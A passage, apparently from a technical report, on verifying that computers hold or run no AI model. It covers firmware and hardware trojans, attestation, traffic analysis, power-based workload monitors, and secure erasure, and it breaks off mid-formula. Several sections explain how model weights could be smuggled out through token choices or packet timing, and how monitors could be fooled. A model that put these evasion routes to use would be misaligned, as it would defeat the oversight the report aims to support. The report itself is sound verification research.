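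To read a file, a scanner gives the file's name to the operating system, which looks up where the file is and sends the drive a list of block numbers. Each number stands for a small piece of storage, often 4,096 bytes, so a 13.5 GB model fills about 3.3 million blocks. The drive has its own small computer, the *controller*. In a solid-state drive, the controller keeps moving data around to spread the wear, so it needs a map from block numbers to positions on the storage chips. It reads the cells at those positions, corrects any errors and sends the data to the operating system, which passes it to the scanner.

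| Layer | Its job | How it could produce a false result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Turns file names into block numbers | Leaves a file out of the list, or returns other contents |
| Drive controller | Turns block numbers into positions on the chips | Returns zeros or old data for some blocks, or reports a smaller drive |
| Storage chips | Hold the bits | Include cells that no block number leads to |

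A *rootkit* is software that hides files or programs by changing what the operating system returns. In 2005 the programmer Mark Russinovich found one on his computer and traced it to the copy protection on a Sony BMG music CD. It removed its own files, and any others whose names began with the same few characters, from the lists that Windows gave to other programs. Russinovich noticed because a tool he had helped write compared Windows' list of files with a second list, built from the raw data on the disk. A file that appears only in the second list is hidden. The comparison fails if the rootkit also changes the raw data on its way to the tool.

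*Firmware* is the software built into a device such as a drive controller. The security company Kaspersky reported in 2015 that a hacking group it called the Equation Group could replace the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands. The new firmware survived reformatting and could maintain a storage area hidden from the operating system. Kaspersky found very few victims, so the technique was probably reserved for important targets. A scanner is unlikely to find such firmware, because most drives have no command for reading it out, and altered firmware could respond to such a command with a copy of the original.

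Some storage is invisible even when no one has tampered with the drive. Drive standards let a manufacturer set a drive to report less than its full size, and IBM used to keep the recovery software for its ThinkPad laptops in such a hidden area. Forensic tools also query the drive's full size, so they find the area easily if the firmware is genuine. Solid-state drives also have spare cells to replace worn ones. A drive sold as one terabyte often has chips that hold about 1,100 GB, and the extra 100 GB could hold seven copies of a 13.5 GB model if the controller did not need the space.

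### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains why reading the source code of every program involved is not enough to verify that a computer reports its own contents truthfully. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave it as his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Thompson's example is a *compiler*, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. But the compiler was written in the language it translated, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated its own source code. After translating this version once, he could delete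 both alterations from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program was then clean, but every new copy of the compiler still contained both alterations.

Thompson concludes that no amount of checking source code protects people who run untrusted code. He adds that he could have altered any other program that handles programs, or even *microcode*, the instructions inside the processor, and that such alterations are harder to detect at lower levels. The prover and the verifier could therefore agree on every line of a scanner's source code and still get a scanner that skips a particular model. The web page *Ken Thompson* (2016) lists real cases of malware spreading through compilers, involving Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015.

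There is a partial answer, which David A. Wheeler worked out in a doctoral dissertation in 2009 under the name *diverse double-compiling*. The verifier

1. translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler,
2. uses the resulting program to translate the same source code again, and
3. compares the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from the first step has different bytes from the suspect compiler, but it follows the same source code, so it should produce the same output. If the suspect compiler contains something that its source code does not, the comparison will show a difference. The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and it fails if both compilers contain the same alteration. Thompson's moral, that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, is therefore a little too strong,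 because the verifier does not need a compiler that is known to be clean.

### Starting from the inspector's own system

The easiest way to deal with a rootkit is for the inspector to start the computer from a USB stick with a different operating system. The rootkit then doesn't run, and the scanner can find it like any other file on the disk.

Other code runs before the inspector's system, however. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists the startup stages. Code fixed permanently in the processor runs first and loads the main board's firmware. The firmware starts a small program called the bootloader, which loads the core of the operating system. Many servers also have a *hypervisor*, which creates virtual machines and can normally read their memory. Altered firmware could start a hypervisor before the USB stick and run the inspector's system inside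 a virtual machine that lacks one of the computer's drives.

Removing the drive and copying it on the inspector's own computer avoids all this, because the prover's processor, main board and operating system are no longer involved in reading it. This should be the default for any serious inspection of a computer with a removable drive. The drive's controller still handles the reads, though, so if its firmware has been altered, the copy may be missing the same blocks as before.

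An inspector who distrusts the controller can take the storage chips off the drive and read them directly. This is slow and may ruin the drive, and the inspector has to work out how the controller mapped the data across the chips to put the pieces in order. On a self-encrypting drive, the chips contain only ciphertext and the key is in the controller. Many phones and recent laptops have storage that can't be unplugged, with a key locked inside the processor. To read the data on these machines, the inspector has to rely on the hardware under suspicion.

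### Lists of approved software

Another approach is to control what the computer can run. An *allowlist* contains the hashes of approved programs, or the signatures of approved publishers, and the operating system blocks everything else. Companies use allowlists against malware, and an allowlist would stop most rootkits from starting.

Lists of approved programs are much less useful against a stored model than against a running one, because weights are data and the lists do not cover them. If a list includes llama.cpp, the user can load any model in its format, and if it includes Python, the user can write a program to run one. A strict list would leave out both. The computer could then store a model but not run it, which might satisfy a treaty on the use of models but not a court order to delete one.

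The operating system also has to enforce the list correctly, so the original problem recurs one layer down. *Secure Boot* addresses this by having the firmware check the bootloader's signature before running the bootloader. That check is only as reliable as the firmware, so manufacturers build the first check in the chain into the processor itself.

### Attestation

Secure Boot stops unapproved software on the machine, but it gives a remote verifier no evidence that it did so. *Attestation* supplies that evidence as a signed report from a chip. It is standard in *trusted execution environments*, areas of a processor that keep a program and its data isolated from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Cloud companies offer these environments to customers who do not want the hardware's owner to read their data.

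The chip starts with *measurement*. It has a register that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice. Before each stage of the start-up runs, the stage before it computes its hash and updates the register:

new value = H(old value followed by H(next program))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Since each value goes into the next one, changing a single bit of the firmware changes the final value, and so does running the stages in a different order. A malicious program that starts later can't restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash.

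Next, the verifier sends the chip a *nonce*, a random number used only once. The chip returns a report containing the nonce, the register's value and details of its firmware, and signs the report with a secret key. The manufacturer put a unique secret into the chip during production and issues certificates that link the signing key to the chip.

The verifier must *check* that the signature matches the report, the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, the nonce is the one it sent (otherwise the prover could resend an old report), and the measurement equals the value for the approved software. It must also reject firmware versions with known security holes.

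A passing report shows that a genuine chip started particular software. It does not show whether the disk holds other files, or what those files are. Two computers that start the same approved system will return the same measurement, even if one has an empty disk and the other a disk full of model weights. The measurement could include the whole disk, but the verifier would need to know the correct hash in advance, and an ordinary disk changes every few seconds.

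A more promising use of attestation is to verify the scanner. The parties agree on a program that searches the disk and outputs only "found" or "not found", and the chip signs the program's result together with a measurement of the program. This would let a prover with medical records or trade secrets allow a search without showing the verifier any files. The scanner would still read the disk through the drive's controller, which the processor's report does not cover.

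Even the claim about software is limited. Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurement is perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. Trail of Bits stressed this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, because settings and start-up options can change what a program does without changing the program itself. The measurement is also taken at launch, so it stays the same if an attacker later takes over the running system and replaces files. Finally, a report may cover only one virtual machine. The same computer could run an unapproved model in a second one, and neither would have any information about the other.

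The scheme also relies on the manufacturer. Anyone who obtains a chip's secret, or who can issue certificates in the manufacturer's name, can sign a report with any measurement they like, without having the chip. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company may trust Intel or AMD, but a government that suspects another government is unlikely to trust a manufacturer based in the other's territory.

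In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that broke the attestation of commercial secure processors. Vendors replied that the products weren't designed to resist attackers with physical access. That answer is reasonable for cloud customers, who mainly worry about other people's software, but it doesn't help a verifier, because the prover owns the machine and can physically tamper with it between inspections.

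### Alterations inside the chip

Even a guarded machine with approved software could contain a chip that differs from its design. A factory might make a malicious change to a circuit, called a *hardware trojan*, without the designer's knowledge. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; extended from a 2013 conference paper) shows how small such a change can be.

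Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called *dopants*, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues changed the type of dopant in a few existing transistors, without adding any transistors or wires. An inverter, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, would then always output 1. They applied this method to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce numbers with 128 unpredictable bits, but the change lets an attacker reduce the count of unpredictable bits to whatever they choose. If they choose 32, an ordinary computer can quickly try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities.

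The altered generator passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests from NIST. It encrypts its internal state before output, so the numbers look random to anyone who does not know which part of the state is fixed. If a chip used such a generator to create its attestation key, somebody who knew about the trojan could guess the key and forge reports. Becker and colleagues built the trojan as a demonstration and noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice.

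They believed that inspecting the chip under a microscope would not reveal the change. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed that it could. They made a test chip that used the same principle, removed its upper layers, and distinguished all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon in electron microscope images. However, the inspector has to photograph a lower layer of the chip, which can take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer.

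*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger test, which compared electron microscope images of four finished chips with their design files. The researchers could not alter the chips, so one of them altered the design files instead, and the others looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the finest structures. They also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million circuit cells.

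These are good results, but the chips in current AI servers have much finer structures and billions of transistors. The comparison also cannot find a backdoor that was already in the design. Making designs harder to tamper with has had mixed success. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

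This kind of inspection also destroys the chip. The verifier can take apart a random sample and use the rest, but if 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 50 has only about a 39% chance of including an altered one (1 − 0.99^50). If the prover altered only the chip in the computer that matters, a sample will almost certainly miss it.

### Thirty years of the same problem in nuclear arms control

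Nuclear weapons inspectors have a similar difficulty. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets about its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on devices called *information barriers*, which take the measurement and display only "pass" or "fail". The host country has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that it contains no hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass.

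In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that after thirty years nobody has demonstrated a device that satisfies both sides of an inspection, because neither side can trust the electronics. They suggest using a processor from the 1970s, the MOS 6502, because hobbyists have mapped all 4,237 of its transistors. Anyone in the 1970s is also unlikely to have built in a backdoor for cheating at a kind of inspection that nobody had yet thought of. Their prototype, built around an Apple IIe home computer, could distinguish slightly different radiation sources in two to three minutes.

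Unfortunately, a disk contains far more data than a radiation measurement. The 6502 runs at about a million cycles a second. Even at an optimistic 100 cycles per byte, hashing a one-terabyte disk would take

10¹² × 100 ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁸ seconds

or just over three years. Other researchers avoid electronics altogether. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, propose a physical method of scrambling the measurement that needs no electronics or software. An inspector can measure a warhead's shape and materials from outside, but nobody can read a solid-state drive without a circuit.

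*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the problem most directly. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". That seems right, since inspecting a chip under a microscope can reveal differences from its design but can't show that the design has no flaw. The paper also calls dopant trojans nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, which is an overstatement given Sugawara and colleagues' result.

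### Two computers that check each other

Cankaya proposes that the prover and the verifier each bring a computer they trust, so they don't need to find a chip that both trust. Both computers do the same calculation on the same data, and a result leaves the room only if the two agree. Either or both computers may contain a trojan, but a false result gets through only if both produce it.

The parties still need some shared equipment to deliver the data, and Cankaya proposes optical splitters because they are simple enough for both to inspect. An optical splitter is made of fused glass fibres, and light entering one fibre leaves through two. It contains no logic that anyone could reprogram, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. A second splitter on the output lets the prover see everything the verifier's computer sends out. The prover converts this output into electrical form and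 back to light to remove signals hidden in the timing or the light itself, and a third splitter lets the verifier confirm that the content has not changed.

To check a disk, the two computers could each hash the incoming data, run the agreed scan and compare results. This would remove much of the reason to dispute the scanner's hardware. The principle is the same as in comparing two unrelated compilers.

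The parties cannot tell from a disagreement alone who caused it. Cankaya mentions stray cosmic rays and software errors as innocent explanations, and says that the parties must agree beforehand on how to investigate. A dishonest device could also cause disagreements to send information, one bit at a time, so the parties need a limit on faults. Leaking a 256-bit key this way would take 256 faults, enough that someone should notice.

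Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and invites corrections, and some of its parts are better supported by evidence than others. SAFER PATH, an earlier system that Cankaya cites, was meant to run programs on banks of different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip, so it did not test whether different hardware fails in different ways. Cankaya also assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment throughout.

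Cankaya's system has a more basic gap when used to search stored data. It mainly records network traffic, which a splitter can copy straight from the cable, with timed challenges to a computer's memory as an optional addition. Data from a disk come through the drive's controller, and if the controller leaves out the weights, both computers will receive the same incomplete data and find no model. The parties could avoid this problem by copying the files the prover needs to a new drive and destroying the old one. But the verifier would want to supply the new drive, whose firmware the prover could reasonably suspect.

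## Network scans and the traces of a running model

A drive with altered firmware can leave a model's weights out of every copy an inspector makes. But when the model runs, the computer has to load the weights and draw power, and it often sends the answers somewhere. An inspector can look for these effects without reading the drive.

### Contacting every address

A network scan looks for computers that offer a service. The scanner sends a short request to an address and a *port*, a number that identifies a service on that computer, and records any reply. There are about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, the most common kind of internet address, which is few enough for a scanner to try them all. Ollama servers normally use port 11434, and one that replies will also list the models it holds.

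SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, spent 293 days searching for such servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (computers that answered) in 130 countries. A little over 30% of the hosts were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

These hosts were not all online at once. The scans found 36% of them only once, while about 13% (some 23,000 hosts) appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of the observations. Home connections often change address, so the total may count some computers more than once.

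The replies can also reveal dormant models, as long as Ollama itself is running. Hosts on home and telecom networks listed more models on average but were less often running one when scanned. SentinelLABS interprets this to mean that people collect models and use them occasionally. Finding the owners is harder, and for 16 to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method, the researchers couldn't even identify the type of network.

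The count misses most of what a verifier would want to know. A newly installed Ollama answers only requests from its own machine, so a scan can't reach it unless the owner changes a setting. The scan also misses servers behind firewalls that block incoming connections, servers on unusual ports, other programs that run models, and every computer that is offline or switched off. Nobody knows how many computers the scan leaves out.

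A computer's failure to answer a network scan is very weak evidence that it holds no model. If 10% of an organisation's computers hold a model and 2% of those would answer a scan from outside, then getting no answer from a particular computer lowers the chance that it holds a model from 10% to about 9.8%. A scan from inside the firewall would reach more machines, but Ollama with its default settings would still not reply. A reply doesn't prove that a model is present either, since anyone can write a program that imitates an Ollama server.

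### What encrypted traffic reveals

Most internet traffic is encrypted, but the addresses on each packet of data are not, because network equipment uses them to deliver it. Someone who watches the connection can record the addresses at both ends and the time and size of every packet. Drawing conclusions from such records is called *traffic analysis*.

The destination is often the most informative part. A long download from Hugging Face suggests that somebody fetched a model, although the site also hosts datasets, and the same file could have come from an ordinary cloud storage service. Timing can show that somebody is using a model over the network, because chatbots often send their answers one token at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging. At 25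 tokens a second, the speed Willison got on his own computer, that makes a steady 5,000 bytes a second. At that rate, non-stop answers would take a month to add up to 13.5 GB.

Copying the model is much faster. Over a connection of 100 Mbit/s,

transfer time = 13.5 GB × 8 ÷ 100 Mbit/s = 108,000 Mbit ÷ 100 Mbit/s = 1,080 seconds

or 18 minutes. Whether this stands out depends on the computer. A home computer that downloads a large video game may receive several times as much. Sending out 13.5 GB is less usual, though a first online backup of somebody's photographs can easily do it. On a hospital workstation that normally sends a few megabytes a day, the transfer would be glaring, while on a server that sends its backups elsewhere every night it could pass for one more backup.

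To notice the difference, the verifier needs a record of what the computer normally does. That record should come from separate equipment, such as the router, because anyone else who controls the computer could keep the transfer out of its log.

Someone who copies the model slowly can also stay below a simple traffic limit. At 1 Mbit/s, the transfer takes 30 hours. Spread over 30 days, it comes to 450 MB a day, about as much as twelve minutes of video at 5 Mbit/s. Carrying the model out on a USB stick creates no network traffic.

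### Weights hidden in a model's answers

Companies that sell access to a model have a harder version of this problem, because their servers must send out so much text, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Someone who took over a server could hide the model's weights in answers that read normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to limit the amount of data such an attacker can smuggle out.

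The method relies on how a language model generates text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server draws one at random according to those probabilities. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a value called the *seed*, so anyone with the model, the user's question and the seed can repeat the draw.

Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 50%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 20%. The server draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 means "cat", one from 0.5 to 0.8 means "dog", and anything higher means "fox". If the seed produces 0.62, the server should send "dog". If it sends "fox", either it has a fault or its words are being chosen to carry a message.

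The verifier can't require an exact match, because computers round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If the seed produces 0.4999, an honest server might send either "cat" or "dog", so the verifier has to accept both, and an attacker could use that choice to send one bit. If the verifier would accept k tokens at some position, the choice there carries at most log₂ k bits. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on how much any attacker can send this way.

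Rinberg and colleagues define security with a game, much as cryptographers do for encryption:

1. The attacker prepares a sender inside the server and a receiver outside.
2. The game draws a seed and a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights.
3. The sender sees both and writes an answer.
4. A checker, called the *warden*, examines the answer and the seed. If it flags the answer, the attacker loses.
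5. The receiver reads the answer and tries to reconstruct all n bits.

A receiver who guesses the n-bit string wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The warden is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and no attacker does much better than guessing. If the warden accepts N different answers, the receiver can tell at most N strings apart, so the attacker wins with probability at most N ÷ 2ⁿ. A 13.5 GB model has 108 billion bits, so the attacker would need a great many answers to send it, and the amount of information each answer can carry matters most.

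The researchers measured this on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. The server had a choice for only about 2% of tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry, which slows the attacker by a factor of at least 200. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model from a system that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days with the check, instead of about one day.

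A small model gets far less protection. At the same rate, a 13.5 GB model would leave that system in under three days.

The paper gives inconsistent false alarm rates, below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, then at a billion tokens a day the first figure would mean up to ten million false alarms daily and the second 100,000.

The check takes fairly little compute, since the model can process a finished answer in a single pass and the verifier needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

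The guarantee depends on the checking server being honest and the log containing every outgoing message. The attacker must also be unable to influence the seeds, predict which messages the verifier will check, or get data out another way. These assumptions are reasonable for a company defending its own servers against an intruder. They are much less reasonable for a verifier who suspects the company, because the company runs both the log and the checking server. Rinberg and colleagues also stress that their method detects smuggling but does not prevent it.

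### Fingerprinting all of a cluster's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues try to do without that trust in a proposal that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026. They would put a device on every data cable between a cluster of AI computers and the outside world. The device would hash everything that passes. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the cluster's owner would have to keep the data.

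Later the verifier picks a hash, and the owner sends the matching data to a separate, secure facility. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that the result has the same hash. If the cluster had sent out the results of undeclared work, the owner would have no declared computation that produces that hash. The verifier never sees the text. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, as in Cankaya's design with two computers that check each other.

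The device also has to remove messages hidden in the packaging of the data:

- Internet packets contain some arbitrary numbers, such as the one at which a connection starts counting. The device overwrites them with random numbers that the two parties generate together. Each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.
- The gaps between packets could carry a message, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
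- With thousands of connections open at once, the order of the packets could carry a great deal of information. The device therefore puts the connections in a fixed order.

The owner could send information even by faking failures and choosing the token at which each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues expect a cluster of 200,000 processors to have about 96 real failures a day. An owner who faked failures at that rate could send about 13 bits with each, or roughly 1,000 bits a day, which is far too few to move a model.

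The variation that Rinberg and colleagues measured is a much bigger leak. It comes to about 0.1 bits per token, and if each processor produces 2,000 tokens a second,

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

That is enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days, or a 13.5 GB model in 45 minutes. The leak per token is the same as in the 200-day example, but this cluster sends out far more text. Cankaya and colleagues call the figure a worst case, since every processor would have to work at full capacity and the attacker would have to control every answer. Software that always gave exactly the same output for the same input would prevent most of the leak, and they report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software.

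Storage should be affordable. The owner of a cluster of 100,000 processors would have to keep an estimated 1,260 million GB a year at most, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The full device still needs testing. It works only if data has no other way to leave, so somebody has to guard the building against radio transmitters and signals sent along power lines. The design doesn't limit hidden data coming in, so weights could in principle arrive disguised as customers' questions.

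Both of these methods monitor a boundary only from the day they are set up, so neither can show where a copy of the model is now if somebody took it out before then.

### Power, heat and magnetic fields

A verifier can also look for signs of the computation itself, because graphics processors report their load, memory use, temperature and power. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such readings to recognise training. The readings came from 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 workloads that ran trained models, and 19 that involved no machine learning.

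*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that its method of identifying workloads from physical side channels was about 98% accurate overall but caught only 43% of cases with the hardest disguise. The paper also points out a more basic weakness, which is that the owner controls the software that delivers the readings and so can invent them or replay old ones from an innocent job.

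Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured the current from outside. They clamped a coil around the supply wires of one Nvidia H200, a processor for AI servers, and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 language models, each in training and in use, and 25 other workloads, including an idle processor. A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, running a finished model and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on models absent from its own training data.

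Training is recognisable because it includes a step that running a model does not. After working out how each weight should change, the processor updates the weights. It spends much of the update waiting for memory, so the current it draws briefly drops.

At 97% accuracy, a monitor running continuously would assign about 500 wrong labels a day for each processor, because a day contains 17,280 five-second periods. A practical monitor would have to wait for several suspicious periods in a row before raising an alarm.

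The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised as running a model. After they had shown the classifier other disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training disguised by three of the four methods. The fourth method mixed small amounts of LoRA training with ordinary use. The classifier caught 48 to 88% of that training, and at least 98% with an extra rule that detects the drop in current. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

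These are strong results for one processor, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test whether somebody could make a running model look like another program, such as a weather simulation. A verifier who wants to rule out any running model needs to know this.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that takes the opposite approach, flagging everything that does not resemble the declared work. The monitor was trained only on recordings of an H200 that was idle or running a small language model. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive periods did not resemble those recordings. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 processors would produce about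 270,000 false alarms a day.

The weak point is that the verifier has to record declared work on the owner's machine. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

This approach would suit a machine that does the same job every day, such as a computer that controls a hospital scanner. An office computer does something new every week, so it would keep setting off the alarm.

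Magnetic fields can reveal a model's structure as well as whether it is running. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used a sensor to record the field while a graphics processor ran image-recognition networks. The signal fell sharply each time the processor finished one step of the network and prepared for the next. From these patterns, the researchers recovered the full structure of networks such as ResNet101. A verifier could use the same technique, but a prover with trade secrets would have good reason to refuse because it would reveal a lot about their model.

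A thermometer is less informative than a power meter. Nearly all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat, so a thermometer gives roughly the same information, but more slowly.

### From a data centre to one graphics card

| | Data centre | One graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Often tens of megawatts or more | Usually a few hundred watts |
| Heat | Needs large cooling equipment | Warms a room slightly |
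| Where to measure | The building's supply cable | The wires inside the computer |
| What looks similar | Other heavy computing | Video games and video editing |

A large data centre is hard to conceal, and a big training run inside it makes its power use rise and fall about once a second, as thousands of processors calculate together and then exchange their results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a simple meter on the building's supply could detect this pattern. With two or more readings a second, the meter identified at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

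The best method found for hiding the rhythm concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training with this method also needed 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

All the power data came from a simulation in which the main workload took 90% of the power available for AI work. The meter detects a rhythm in power use, so other machinery with a similar cycle would also set it off. More importantly for a certificate of absence, the comparison data centre, which had no large training run, was still running finished models for users and a few small training runs in the background. A reading of "no large training run" therefore doesn't show that a building contains no AI models.

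*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much computation, of any type, could be hidden in a power record. In a large building, even a small uncertainty in the record could hide a lot of computation. If the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre can't account for 1% of its power, that megawatt could supply about 1,400 processors at 700 watts each. One such processor is enough to run a model with 27 billion parameters.

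A single graphics card at home is even harder to notice from outside. If a card draws 300 watts and produces 25 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds and uses about 1.7 watt-hours, less than a fiftieth of the energy needed to boil a litre of water. An inspector could not tell from the household's electricity meter whether somebody had asked a model a question or briefly played a game. To find out, the inspector would need to put a sensor inside the computer and leave it there.

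### A model that nobody runs

A dormant model leaves none of these traces, although a sensor already in place may detect someone starting it. Reading a 13.5 GB model from a disk at 500 MB a second takes 27 seconds, and then the processor has to begin work. But the sensor covers only the computer it is attached to. A disconnected drive uses no electricity and does not respond to scans, and its owner can plug it into a different computer.

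## Overwriting the memory instead of searching it

A dormant model gives off no signal, and an encrypted one looks like random data. A verifier who is free to destroy a computer's contents can avoid both problems by filling all of its storage with other data. If the new data take up all the space, they have erased the model, whatever form it was in.

The idea comes from research on cheap devices such as industrial sensors, which are easy to infect with malware and too weak to run antivirus software. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik tried to ensure that no malware could remain on such a device, instead of trying to find it. In a *proof of secure erasure*, the device shows that its memory is full of data chosen by the verifier. "Memory" here includes disks and anything else that can store data.

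### Why a full memory has no room for a model

In the simplest version, the verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, and the device sends it all back. The data must be random because a device can compress anything with a pattern. For example, it could replace a trillion zeros with the short instruction "write a trillion zeros" and use the rest of its memory for a model.

A counting argument shows how much room is left. A device with a capacity of C bits can be in 2^C different states. Suppose it receives n random bits and can later return all of them. Each of the 2^n possible messages then needs its own states, because a device that was in the same state after two different messages could not tell which one to return. On average, each message has

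2^C ÷ 2^n = 2^(C − n)

states, enough to store C − n other bits. If the verifier fills at least C − s bits, at most s bits remain for anything else. For example, a 3-bit memory has eight states. If it has to remember a 2-bit message, there are two states for each of the four possible messages, so it can store one more bit.

A cheater could happen to receive a message that compresses well, but the chance of saving k bits this way is at most 1 in 2^k. For 100 bits, a tiny part of any model, that is about 1 in 10³⁰.

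The bound holds for encrypted, obfuscated and hidden models alike, because it concerns only their size. But s is never zero, since the program that receives and returns the data has to be stored somewhere. If 1 GiB (2³⁰ bytes) is left over, it could hold

2³⁰ × 8 ÷ 4 ≈ 2.1 billion parameters

at 4 bits each. That rules out a model with 27 billion parameters, but not a small language model of the kind that runs on a phone.

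### From random data to a short seed

Perito and Tsudik's basic protocol uses two small routines in read-only memory, which malware can read but not change. One writes the verifier's random bits to memory, and the other sends them back. The verifier then sends the device its new software. The proof assumes that the memory has a fixed size, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test, but it doesn't depend on how fast a cheater can compute.

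Sending everything back is slow over a sensor's radio, so in a second version the device returns only a short fingerprint of the data. The last bits to arrive are the key for calculating the fingerprint, so the device can't start until it has them and must store everything that came before. Karame and Li (2015) found in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors* that the existing protocols still took considerable time and energy on old sensors, and proposed a more efficient one.

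In all these versions, the verifier has to send as much data as the device can hold. It would be easier to send a short seed and let the device generate the data from it, but the verifier would then have to make generating the data slow and set a deadline. With an ordinary pseudorandom generator, a cheater could keep the seed and the model, and calculate whatever part of the data the verifier asked for. The counting argument doesn't apply to data that anyone can rebuild from a few bytes.

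*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the development of such protocols. In 2011, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proposed one that makes the device calculate a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones. Its running time grows with the square of the memory size, so it is impractical for a large disk. Karvelas and Kiayias found a much faster method in 2014, but could prove only that it erases 1/32 of the memory. On a one-terabyte disk, that could leave almost 970 GB for models.

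These protocols also assumed that the device had no outside help, because a cheater could otherwise pass the verifier's questions to an accomplice with a large empty disk. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming all other radio signals nearby. Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some frequencies. The verifier can instead time each answer, because a signal takes time to reach a distant accomplice and return. Trujillo-Rasua proved that no protocol is secure if the accomplice can be arbitrarily close to the verifier, but that any minimum distance above zero is enough in theory.

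*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) turns this into three protocols and proves a limit on a cheater's chance of success in each, even with a distant accomplice. In one protocol the verifier sends all the random data, while the other two use a seed.

### How the version with a seed works

The seed protocols use a *graph*, which is a set of numbered points, called nodes, connected by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each node n has a label:

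L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(p_k))

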